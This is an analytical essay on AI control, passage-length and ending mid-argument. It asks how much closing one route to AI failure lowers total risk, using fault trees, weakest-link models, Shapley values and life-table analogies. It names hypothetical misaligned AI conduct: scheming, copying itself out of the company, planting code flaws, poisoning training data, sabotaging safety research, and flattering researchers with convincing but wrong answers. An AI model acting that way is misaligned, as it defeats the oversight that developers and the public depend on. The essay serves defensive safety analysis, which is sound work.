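# The value of closing one route to failure while others stay open in AI control

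## What does it mean to close one route to failure?

AI control is the branch of AI safety that studies how to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if the system is trying to. Control measures include software that monitors the system, limits on the files and networks it can reach, and human review of the code it writes. Alignment research, by contrast, aims to build systems that do not try to cause harm. Control is a hedge against the possibility that alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) frames the problem as the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the system is scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

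A serious failure can usually happen in more than one way, and developers tend to close these routes one at a time. They patch a flaw, add a monitor, or cut off access to a sensitive machine. Each fix takes money and staff time, and its value is hard to judge because the other routes stay open.

Developers can set out their reasoning about such failures in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from older safety-critical engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have adopted it. For a safety case that rests on control, the first step in *Safety Cases* (2024) is to list the strategies an untrustworthy user or AI system could use to cause an unacceptable outcome. A red team, a group that attacks a system for its owner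 or an evaluator to find its weaknesses, draws up the list. This can be a large job. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described a pilot report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, involved hundreds of people, and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm.

### Routes and layers

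A route is one way a serious failure can happen. Closing a route means reducing the chance of failure by that route to zero or nearly zero. Any one route left open is enough for failure. A route may have several safeguards, called layers, which together form its stack. A failure gets through by that route only if every layer fails to stop it.

A simplified case has two routes, and two layers guard one of them:

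```
A serious failure happens if

   ROUTE 1: the system copies itself out of the company
       the cap on outgoing data misses it
       AND the network monitor misses it

OR

   ROUTE 2: the system plants a flaw in the company's code
       the human code reviewer misses it
```

A route leads to failure only if all of its safeguards fail, but any one route is enough to cause failure. If the network monitor breaks down, the cap on outgoing data may still stop the copying. But if the code reviewer makes a mistake, no other safeguard is there to catch it, and the two good safeguards on route 1 don't help.

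In reliability engineering, a series system fails if any one component fails, and a parallel system fails only if all its components fail (*Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*, 2022). The defences of separate routes are in series, since each of them has to hold, while the layers on a single route are in parallel. A minimal cut set is a set of components whose joint failure is enough to make the system fail, but which would no longer be enough if any component were removed from the set. The diagram has two minimal cut sets, one containing the data cap and the network monitor, and the other containing only the code reviewer.

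How much one component matters depends heavily on how the components are arranged. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) uses a standard measure called Birnbaum importance: the system's reliability with a given component working, minus its reliability with that component broken. Suppose two components each work 90% of the time, independently. In series, the system works 90% of the time when the given component works and never when it is broken, so the importance is 0.9. In parallel, the two figures are 100% and 90%, so the importance is 0.1. Losing the only safeguard on a route therefore reduces reliability much more than losing one of two.

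Security engineers use the same structure to describe attacks. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) drew the ways to open a safe as a tree with the goal at the top. The OR branches are picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, and exploiting a bad installation. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND branch, because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), who surveyed two decades of work on attack trees, trace Schneier's way of calculating with them to fault trees, which engineers use to analyse how a system can fail. The same kind of diagram can therefore describe both accidents and attacks, although the numbers in it behave differently in the two cases.

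Layered safeguards can look wasteful until they are needed. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation sequence. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth prevented a detonation. On an ordinary day, that fourth mechanism would have seemed nearly worthless. The number of layers can also overstate how much protection they provide, since this single accident disabled three at once.

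Real systems are more complicated than the diagram. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help bring about a catastrophe, including escaping the company's computers, poisoning later models' training data, and sabotaging safety research. The company lists and grades the mitigating factors for each pathway. Monitoring is listed for all eight, graded "moderate" on five and "weak" on three. Better monitoring would therefore reduce the risk on several routes without necessarily closing any. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that several controls can address the same way of failing, and a single control can address several.

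The number of routes can also change, since a developer can open one in the same month it closes another. When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 generally available later in 2026, it still put the overall alignment risk at "very low" but noted that wider access had created new pathways to harm.

### The value of a fix

The marginal value of a fix is the risk before it minus the risk after it, with everything else left as it was:

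marginal value = R(before) − R(after)

Nuclear engineers formalized this idea in the 1980s. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, defines the "risk reduction worth" of a safety feature by comparing the present risk with the risk if the feature worked perfectly. It expresses this comparison both as a ratio and as a difference, and the difference is marginal value in the sense used here. It also defines "risk achievement worth", which compares the present risk with the risk if the feature failed altogether.

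The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose that each layer on route 1 misses 10% of attempts and that the layers miss independently, so that 1% of attempts get past both. Making the data cap perfect would bring that 1% down to zero, a gain of one percentage point. Losing the cap would raise it to 10%, a loss of nine. The cap is well worth maintaining and hardly worth improving. A developer deciding what to fix next needs the first figure, and one deciding what to switch off needs the second. (The Anthropic report also uses the word "marginal", but for the risk its models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose.)

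Subtracting one amount of risk from another requires a definition of risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation, and split it into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. The same complaint applies to marginal value, because nearly all the difficulty of calculating it lies in knowing R.

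Part of that difficulty is that R depends on the other open routes. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the price of the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead. The fix adds $60,000 to the cost of one route but only $40,000 to the cost of getting in. If the thugs were available for $25,000, the same pay rise would add only $5,000 to the cost of getting in.

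It also matters whether the threat is an accident or an adaptive attacker, meaning one who studies the defences and changes the attack to suit them. A corroded pipe does not respond to the repair of the pipe beside it. A burglar who finds the front door locked may well walk round to the back. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a useful way to write this down. At each step of a task, the chance that an AI agent oversteps its limits is the product of two factors:

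e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-bounds attempt, and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds if made. Closing a route pushes b towards zero on that route. If the threat is an accident, a doesn't change on the other routes, but if it is an attacker, a may rise on them because the attacker can redirect blocked attempts to them. Bouke similarly cautions against treating a and b as separate causes, because the tendency to make an attempt depends on what the surroundings allow and which earlier attempts they blocked.

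Failures involving AI systems can be accidents or attacks. A model that deletes a database by mistake looks like an accident, while a person trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot is an attacker. AI control deliberately takes the pessimistic view. Control arguments in *Safety Cases* rest on the assumption that some users and AI systems will pursue their best strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome. This is sensible for a safety case, though it may be a poor description of how a given model usually behaves.

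The last choice is whether to measure a fix by how much it lowers the probability of failure or by how much it raises the effort an attacker needs. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that expert attackers can still consistently get round the safeguards on leading AI models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. The safeguards have therefore achieved little if judged by whether a determined expert eventually succeeds, but a lot if judged by the hours that expert needs.

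Both units are valid, but converting between them requires knowing who the attackers are. Raising the cost of an attack from $20,000 to $60,000 stops attackers whose budgets lie between those sums. It doesn't stop richer attackers, and poorer ones already couldn't afford that route. Schneier made the related point that if a safe's contents are worth only $100,000, its owner can ignore any attack that costs more.

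### Four routes

We can use an invented example to compare different accounts of what a fix is worth. Suppose an AI system has four routes to a serious failure. A single attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding on route A, 30% on route B, 10% on route C and 5% on route D. All four routes lead to the same harm, so only the probabilities matter. These probabilities take the current defenses into account, so 40% of attempts on route A get past every layer in its stack.

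The four percentages apply to a route "when tried once", so in Bouke's terms they are values of b. The example gives no values of a, and it leaves open how often anyone tries each route and whether someone who fails on one tries another. Assuming single attempts is also a simplification. Anthropic judges that some of its eight pathways would take only a few difficult actions, while others would require a model to misbehave in small ways very often.

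Three models fill these gaps differently. The weakest-link model assumes that an attacker will find and take the easiest open route, so total risk equals the risk from that route. In the additive model, each route has an independent chance of failure, and small chances roughly add up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this form for cyberattacks, summing attempts times success rate times harm over all pathways. The correlated-layers model draws on the concern in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that safety techniques may fail together. In this model, layers tend to miss the same cases, so we can't simply multiply their miss rates.

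The weakest-link and additive models are incompatible accounts of how routes combine. The correlated-layers model describes what happens within a single route, so a developer could accept it alongside either of the others. In the example, if someone calculated the 5% for route D by multiplying the miss rates of its layers, the true figure may be much higher.

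## When does closing one route change nothing?

The weakest-link model began in the economics of public goods, meaning things such as flood defences that protect everyone in a place whether or not they helped to build them. Economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what each person puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total:

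X = min(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ)

*Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) retells Hirshleifer's example of a circular island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a wedge of land running from the centre to the sea and decides how high to build the dike on it. That height is the citizen's contribution, x. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the lowest dike sets the protection everybody gets, X, and a citizen whose dike is already higher than a neighbour's gains nothing by raising it.

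Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems that depend on the work of several people. The probability that the system works is P(F), where F combines their efforts in one of three ways:

```
Total effort:   F = x1 + x2
Weakest link:   F = min(x1, x2)
Best shot:      F = max(x1, x2)
```

Varian illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. In the total effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. In the weakest link case, the wall's height varies and the city is only as safe as its lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. The separate routes to an AI failure resemble stretches of one wall, while the layers on a single route are more like several walls.

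Varian then asks how hard people work when each chooses alone, weighing the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by working harder than the person who works least, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Adding people whose costs differ makes it more likely that someone has a very low ratio, so reliability falls. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio does all the work, so reliability rises as the group grows.

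The fall isn't inevitable. If all the contributors have the same costs and benefits, their number makes no difference. A planner who could set everyone's effort would go by the average cost of effort instead of the highest. A developer that runs all its own defences is closer to the planner, while one that relies on outside suppliers and loosely coordinated teams is closer to Anarchia. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* applies such results to software. Harvard's summary of the article advises companies to hire more testers and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, whereas testing may depend on everyone's combined effort.

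### The four routes under this model

For an attacker choosing among routes, the lowest point of the wall is the route where an attempt is most likely to succeed. If the attacker makes one attempt, by the best open route, then

R = the highest success rate among the open routes

In the example from the previous section, the success rates are 40% on route A, 30% on B, 10% on C and 5% on D, so the risk is 40%. Closing A sends the attacker to B and lowers the risk to 30%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Closing B alone gains nothing, because the attacker still uses A. Closing both leaves C as the best route, at 10%, and gains 30 points, three times the sum of the gains from closing each alone.

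Work on A also stops helping long before A is fully closed. Cutting its success rate from 40% to 30% produces the full 10-point gain, and cutting it from 30% to zero adds nothing until someone deals with B. Raising the price of the bribe in Schneier's safe example had the same limit.

If B is as easy as A, at 40%, closing only one of them gains nothing, but closing both still gains 30 points. A developer who required each fix to show a benefit on its own would make neither.

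Laboratory experiments suggest that groups do get stuck in this way. In the standard game that Caparrós and colleagues use, each of eight players picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns

20 × (lowest number picked) − 10 × (own number) + 60

If all eight players pick 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only 10, while picking 1 guarantees 70. Players in such games usually pick lower numbers as the rounds go on. Caparrós and colleagues let players join a group in which each member proposed a number and the lowest proposal applied to every member. This stopped the decline, although the players still fell short of the best outcome. The lesson for separate teams working on A and B is probably to commit to both fixes together, since neither team can justify its own fix while it doubts that the other will be made.

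### Sharing out the credit

If closing A and B together gains 30 points, it seems wrong to give B's fix no credit. The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint gain. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are fixes, and a fix's Shapley value is its average gain over every order in which the developer could close the routes.

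*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the formula as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S with i) − U(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of fixes that leaves out fix i. U(S) is the fall in risk from making the fixes in S, |S| is the number of fixes in S, and n is the total number of fixes. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the fixes in S come before fix i. Shapley proved in 1953 that only this method of dividing a gain among players, which here are the fixes, meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total gain, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never adds anything must get nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share must equal the sum of its shares in the two games.

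There are 24 orders for four routes, but the weakest-link case has a shortcut. Divide the 40% risk into slices:

- The lowest 5 points last as long as any route is open, so they disappear only when the developer closes the last of the four. Each route is equally likely to be last, and each gets 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points.
- The next 5 points, from 5% to 10%, last as long as A, B or C is open. Each of those gets 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67.
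- The 20 points from 10% to 30% depend on A and B, which get 10 each.
- The top 10 points depend on A alone.

Adding up each route's slices gives 22.9 points for A, 12.9 for B, 2.9 for C and 1.3 for D, which together make up the full 40. Airports can use the same arithmetic to share the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths.

| Route | Success rate | Gain from closing it alone | Gain when closing in the order A, B, C, D | Shapley value | Gain from closing it last |
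|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 10 | 22.9 | 40 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 20 | 12.9 | 30 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| D | 5% | 0 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |

B's fix gains nothing in the 12 orders where it comes before A's, and between 20 and 30 points in the other 12. The average doesn't show that spread, and it treats all orders as equally likely, which may be unrealistic. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* covers variants that give some orders more weight. If the developer is certain to close A first and B second, B's fix gains 20 points and A's gains only 10.

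The last column matters once all four routes are closed. Undoing B's fix would then raise the risk from zero to 30%, so a fix that didn't reduce the risk when it was made can still be dangerous to remove. Nuclear engineers call the reduction in risk from making a fix its risk reduction worth, and the increase from removing it its risk achievement worth.

A fix's Shapley value also depends on the other routes. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide up the chance that at least one of three networked devices, two servers and a sensor, is compromised. When the two servers become equally exposed, the sensor's share falls even though its risk hasn't changed, because its contribution is more often redundant. In the four-route example, raising B from 30% to 40% cuts the value of A's fix from 22.9 points to 17.9.

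The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit among the fixes in a finished programme, but a poor guide to choosing a single fix. A developer who can afford only one should compare the gains from closing each route alone. Only A's is above zero. The Shapley calculation credits closing B and C with a combined 15.8 points, but a developer who runs out of money after closing those two still faces a 40% risk.

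### What the model assumes

The zero value of closing route B assumes an attacker who knows every route, can switch between them freely, and needs only one success. Security writers often make similar assumptions. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, treat a defence as only as strong as its weakest target, reasoning that attackers can strike anywhere. Relaxing any of the three assumptions can change which fixes are worth making.

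The value of closing a route depends on what attackers know. If half of them overlook route A, the easiest, and use B instead, the risk is halfway between 40% and 30%, or 35%. Closing A then lowers the risk by only 5 points, because everyone uses B at 30%. Closing B, which changes nothing against fully informed attackers, now lowers the risk by 10 points, because the attackers who overlooked A must fall back on C.

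Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* contains a formula for such intermediate cases. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Setting every weight to one gives the ordinary sum. Setting the smallest contribution's weight to one and the rest to zero gives the weakest-link rule. The case of half-informed attackers corresponds to a weight of one half on each of the two weakest points.

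The developer's ignorance has the opposite effect. If the attacker has found a fifth route with a 50% success rate that the red team missed, closing A, B, C and D would cut the measured risk from 40% to zero but leave the true risk at 50%.

Whether attackers switch freely between routes is easier to test against data. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied two million records of attacks detected by the security company Symantec. They argue that writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw, takes so much work up front that attackers keep using an old one for as long as it remains profitable. The records mostly fit this argument, since mass attackers generally used one exploit per software version and left that version's other flaws alone. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits.

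The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers exploited both, but the code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work. This supports the view that the effort of switching holds attackers back. When switching takes a lot of effort, closing the route in use helps more than the weakest-link model predicts, because some attackers will delay switching or give up.

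That evidence covers attackers who go after large numbers of ordinary machines. Allodi and colleagues distinguish them from specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets and tailor the whole attack. The researchers also could not link attacks to individuals, and a shortage of people who can write exploits might produce a similar pattern. An AI system that can write new code quickly, inside a company whose computers it already uses, may be closer to the Internet Explorer case than to the typical mass attacker. Later evidence on how often attackers move is mixed.

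*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the traditional rule that a defender must block every possible attack, since one success is enough for the attacker. If that rule is right, blocking almost every attack is no better than blocking none, and nearly every security measure has a marginal benefit of zero. In the four-route example, the rule amounts to assuming a 100% success rate on each open route, so closing a route helps only if it is the last one open.

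Herley accepts the rule for high-assurance settings with a persistent attacker, but thinks it absurd for the internet as a whole. Two billion users cannot each face a determined attacker, since even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. Most users ignore most security advice without being regularly harmed. Criminals who want money also need their average gain to exceed their average cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This might open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

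AI control is closer to the setting where Herley accepts the traditional rule, since the adversary may be persistent and a catastrophe need not be profitable. Even so, Alex Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* (2018) gives reasons to doubt that one open route makes the other defences worthless. It disputes the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. If a program runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, an attacker who exploits one flaw needs a second to get out. Monitoring can reverse the saying, since an attacker who makes one detectable mistake may lose the chance to finish.

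Suppose a new monitor catches a quarter of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on each of the four routes. The monitor closes no route, but it lowers the success rate on A from 40% to 30% and the rates on the other routes in proportion, so the attacker can't escape it by switching. The risk falls by 10 percentage points, as much as if A were closed completely.

By Gaynor's standard, defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the assets are worth. Varian sketches a similar contest, in which the chance that a system works depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to its stakes than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the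 attacker keeps attacking. A modest fix could therefore be worth a great deal near the point where the advantage changes sides and very little elsewhere.

Varian's conclusion is plausible as an intuition, but its derivation is flawed. It assumes that extra defence brings diminishing returns. Because only the difference between the two sides' efforts counts, extra attack must then bring increasing returns, and the equation meant to give the attacker's best level of effort gives the worst one.

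The economic view also depends on judging the attacker correctly. Gaynor warns that defenders can wrongly conclude that a system is secure if they overrate its monitoring, or if they plan for amateurs and face an intelligence agency instead. Developers tend to overestimate how hard their own protections are to get past, so Gaynor wants red teams to measure the difficulty.

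## When does every fix reduce the risk?

Every fix reduces the total risk when the failures are accidents, because preventing one accident leaves the others as likely as before. The additive model gives the size of the reduction. Under the weakest-link model, closing only route B doesn't reduce the risk, because the attacker uses route A anyway.

The model also applies to attacks, as long as blocked attackers don't switch to another route. This condition holds if each route has its own attackers who know only that route, or if one attacker tries every route regardless of what happens on the others. The mass attackers in the Symantec records, who generally stuck to one exploit per software version, came fairly close to the first case.

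### Adding up the routes

Let p be the chance that a given route leads to a failure. The system stays safe only if no route does, and if the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of the (1 − p) terms. The total risk is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

When every p is small, R is close to their sum. Four routes with chances of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.05% add up to 0.85%, and the formula gives 0.848%. The chances in the four-route example are a hundred times larger, and there the shortcut breaks down. They add up to 85%, but if someone tries every route once, the risk is

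1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 64%

The sum is too high because it counts a case twice if two routes would both have led to failure.

Closing route i replaces its (1 − p) with 1. Subtracting the new risk from the old one leaves

value of closing route i = pᵢ × (the product of (1 − p) over all the other routes)

Closing route i reduces the risk by the chance that route i causes a failure multiplied by the chance that no other route does. Closing A first reduces the risk by 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 24 percentage points. Closing A last reduces it by the full 40, because no other route is left to cause the failure.

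| Route | Success rate | Gain from closing it alone | Gain when closing in the order A, B, C, D | Gain from closing it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 23.9 | 23.9 | 40 |
| B | 30% | 15.4 | 25.7 | 30 |
| C | 10% | 4.0 | 9.5 | 10 |
| D | 5% | 1.9 | 5 | 5 |

Closing B alone gains 15 points here, but it gained nothing under the weakest-link model. If the developer closes A and then B, the second fix gains slightly more than the first, although B is the less dangerous route. The Shapley value could again average these gains over every order. The last column is the same in both models because only one route is left, so there is nothing to combine.

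Partial fixes to A now keep reducing the risk even after its success rate, p, falls below B's 30%. The risk falls linearly with p, so halving p reduces the risk half as much as closing A would.

A missed route also distorts the calculation less. Suppose the red team overlooks a fifth route with a 50% chance of failure. The true risk is then 82%, and each fix on the developer's list reduces the risk by half as much as the developer thinks, but the ranking of the fixes stays the same. Closing all four known routes still lowers the true risk to 50%.

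Closing one route can reduce the risk much less when an adversary tries repeatedly. If someone tries each route ten times, with independent results, the risk is 99.996%, and closing A lowers it only to 99.4%. Every fix still reduces the risk, but by so little that Herley's traditional rule, under which blocking almost every attack is no better than blocking none, is nearly right. The additive model can then be almost as discouraging as the weakest-link model.

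All of these figures assume that the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose one thing, such as the model's skill on the day, determines the result on every route, so that any attempt good enough to succeed on B would also have succeeded on A. The risk is then 40% and closing A lowers it by 10 points, which are the weakest-link figures. If no two routes could ever succeed in the same case, the risk would be the full 85% and closing A would lower it by 40 points. So even with every route tried once, the value of closing A can be anywhere from 10 to 40 points, depending on how much the successes overlap.

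### How reliability engineers rank components

Birnbaum importance and risk reduction worth are two of several measures that engineers use to rank the parts of a system. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, sets out the main ones and warns that the literature doesn't always define them consistently. Applied to whole routes, they are:

```
Birnbaum importance       = R(route i certain to fail) − R(route i closed)
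Improvement potential     = R − R(route i closed)
Criticality importance    = [R − R(route i closed)] / R
Risk reduction worth      = R / R(route i closed)
Fussell-Vesely importance = P(route i failed, given a failure) = pᵢ / R
```

Birnbaum importance for route i is the chance that no other route fails, and it doesn't depend on pᵢ. Multiplying it by pᵢ gives the improvement potential, which equals the marginal value of a fix that closes the route completely. Most fixes don't, so Rausand also describes a "credible" version, which uses the best reliability the engineers could realistically achieve.

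In general, Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed. For a component in several cut sets, engineers usually approximate it by adding up the probabilities of those sets and dividing by R. Here each route counts as a single component, so the last line involves only one cut set.

| Route | Birnbaum | Improvement potential | Criticality | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
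|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 23.9 points | 37% | 62% | 1.60 |
| B | 0.51 | 15.4 points | 24% | 47% | 1.32 |
| C | 0.40 | 4.0 points | 6% | 16% | 1.07 |
| D | 0.38 | 1.9 points | 3% | 8% | 1.03 |

All five measures rank the routes in the same order, but their values differ a lot. After a failure, there is a 62% chance that route A was among the routes that failed, but only a 37% chance that closing A would have prevented the failure. In the remaining cases where A failed, another route failed as well. A developer who counts the past incidents in which A played a part will therefore overestimate the value of closing it.

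The gap shrinks when the probabilities are small, which may be why engineers often treat the two measures as one. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the conversion RRW = 1/(1 − FV), where RRW is risk reduction worth and FV is Fussell-Vesely importance. The conversion is exact if criticality replaces FV, and for route A it then gives the 1.60 in the table, whereas FV as defined here would give 2.66.

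Birnbaum importance also shows where better data would help. An error of one percentage point in the estimate for A shifts the calculated total risk by 0.6 points, while the same error for D shifts it by 0.38. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, then focusing on getting good data for the components that matter most.

When several layers guard one route, improving the stronger layer can reduce the risk more than improving the weaker one. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attempts and another misses 50%, independently, so that 5% get past both. Cutting the better layer's miss rate by five percentage points lowers the joint rate to 2.5%, but the same cut to the worse layer's rate lowers it only to 4.5%. More generally, Rausand concludes that Birnbaum importance favours improving the weakest component of a series system and the strongest component of a parallel one. The rule assumes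 that a point of improvement is equally hard to achieve on either layer, but it may well be harder on a layer that is already good.

These rankings have practical consequences in nuclear power, where a rule change by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) let operators of American reactors drop certain special requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), had already pointed out weaknesses in the measures. It noted that engineers usually rank items one at a time, although a group can matter even if no member does. For example, fifty routes that each have a 1% chance of failure have a combined risk of 39.5%, about the same as route A. Closing any one of them lowers that risk by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who assessed them individually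 could dismiss all fifty as too small to fix.

The committee also called the choice of measure "somewhat arbitrary", and the thresholds varied between applications. One scheme rated an item highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either was very high by itself. Nobody knew how these thresholds related to the frequency of reactor accidents. The committee preferred to calculate each decision's effect on total risk directly wherever possible. That seems the right advice for AI developers too, since a safety case has to show that total risk is within a limit, and a ranking alone can't show that.

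### What curing cancer would add

Demographers use the same product to study causes of death with life tables, which show how many people survive to each age. The chance of reaching a given age is the product of the chances of escaping each cause of death until then. Eliminating a cause sets its factor to 1, just as closing a route does.

*What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated* (Keyfitz, 1977) estimates that curing cancer, which accounted for nearly 18% of American deaths, would have prevented 350,000 deaths in the following year. Yet at 1964 death rates, a cure would have added only 2.265 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men.

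Keyfitz named this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. The benefit of a cure depends on how long the people it saves would live before another cause killed them. It is therefore too simple to say that a cure would cut deaths by 18%, or that it would cut them by nothing in the long run because everyone dies of something. If a cure saved 30,000 people in one month, only about 24 of them would die of something else before the month was out. But they would face high rates of heart disease as they aged.

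The existence of other causes doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 3%. If the death rate were the same at every age, removing 18% of it would lengthen life by 22%, since 1 ÷ 0.82 is 1.22. Real death rates climb steeply, so the next cause is never far off for somebody old enough to get cancer. Keyfitz measured the effect with a constant for each cause:

Hᵢ = −∫ l(a) ln lᵢ(a) da ÷ ∫ l(a) da

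Here l(a) is the chance of surviving to age a, and lᵢ(a) is the chance of surviving to that age if cause i were the only one. Cutting deaths from cause i by 1% raises life expectancy by about Hᵢ per cent. For cancer among American men in 1964, Hᵢ was 0.03. The values of Hᵢ for separate causes add up exactly, because logarithms turn products into sums, but the gains from eliminating whole causes do not. The total for men was about 0.2, so a 1% fall in all death rates at every age would have raised life expectancy by only about 0.2%. If everyone died at exactly 75, the total would be zero.

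In 1930 the total had been 0.33. Keyfitz concluded that medicine faced diminishing returns, because earlier advances had removed diseases that killed the young, and the remaining causes of death were concentrated in old age. This is consistent with the rule that a fix is worth more once other routes to failure are closed. Removing other causes of death makes a cancer cure more valuable, since more people live long enough to need one, and men's cancer constant rose from 0.019 to 0.030 between 1930 and 1964 (changes in cancer rates may explain some of the rise). Returns still diminished because the causes with the most to gain from removal were removed first.

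Later estimates are similar. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) puts an American's chance of dying of heart disease at 31% and of cancer at 22%. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer would add more than 3. *The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) calculates that eliminating cancer in Germany would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth.

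The same cure looks much more impressive in other units. ITIF's *Eliminating Cancer Deaths Generate 186 Trillion Total Economic Benefits* (2026) summarises an estimate that ending American cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths over 35 years and save 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death averted. If roughly a fifth of the population gained 12 years each, the average gain across everyone would be a little under three years, so the two kinds of figure are compatible.

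Keyfitz regarded the life-table gains as upper limits. The calculation assumes that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age, but they are probably frailer. More fundamentally, cancer and heart disease might both be effects of ageing. Curing either would then achieve little, and the proper target would be ageing itself. The same objection applies to a list of routes to an AI failure if several of them share an underlying cause.

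For choosing between research projects, Keyfitz proposed a simple test. If the same money could eliminate a fraction Dᵢ of one cause or a fraction Dⱼ of another, spend it on the first if

Hᵢ × Dᵢ > Hⱼ × Dⱼ

A major cause of death is therefore a poor investment if research can hardly reduce it.

### Is AI control aimed at a small share of the risk?

A dispute about AI safety research depends on similar arithmetic. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argued that control addresses only a small slice of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Wentworth divides the danger into two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which has roughly human ability and can speed up research a great deal. The second is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which Wentworth expects to be disastrous unless somebody first solves some hard technical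 problems. On this account, control research deals with deliberate subversion by the early systems and isn't meant to work on much stronger ones.

Wentworth's main worry about early AI is "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. In his story, a company asks its AI how to make a superintelligence safe and receives a convincing but mistaken answer. The company can't test the answer without building the superintelligence, so it builds it, and disaster follows without any scheming by the AI. In variants of the story, the AI flatters the researchers' favourite ideas, the company uses a simplified version of a good solution, or its leaders never seriously ask for a solution.

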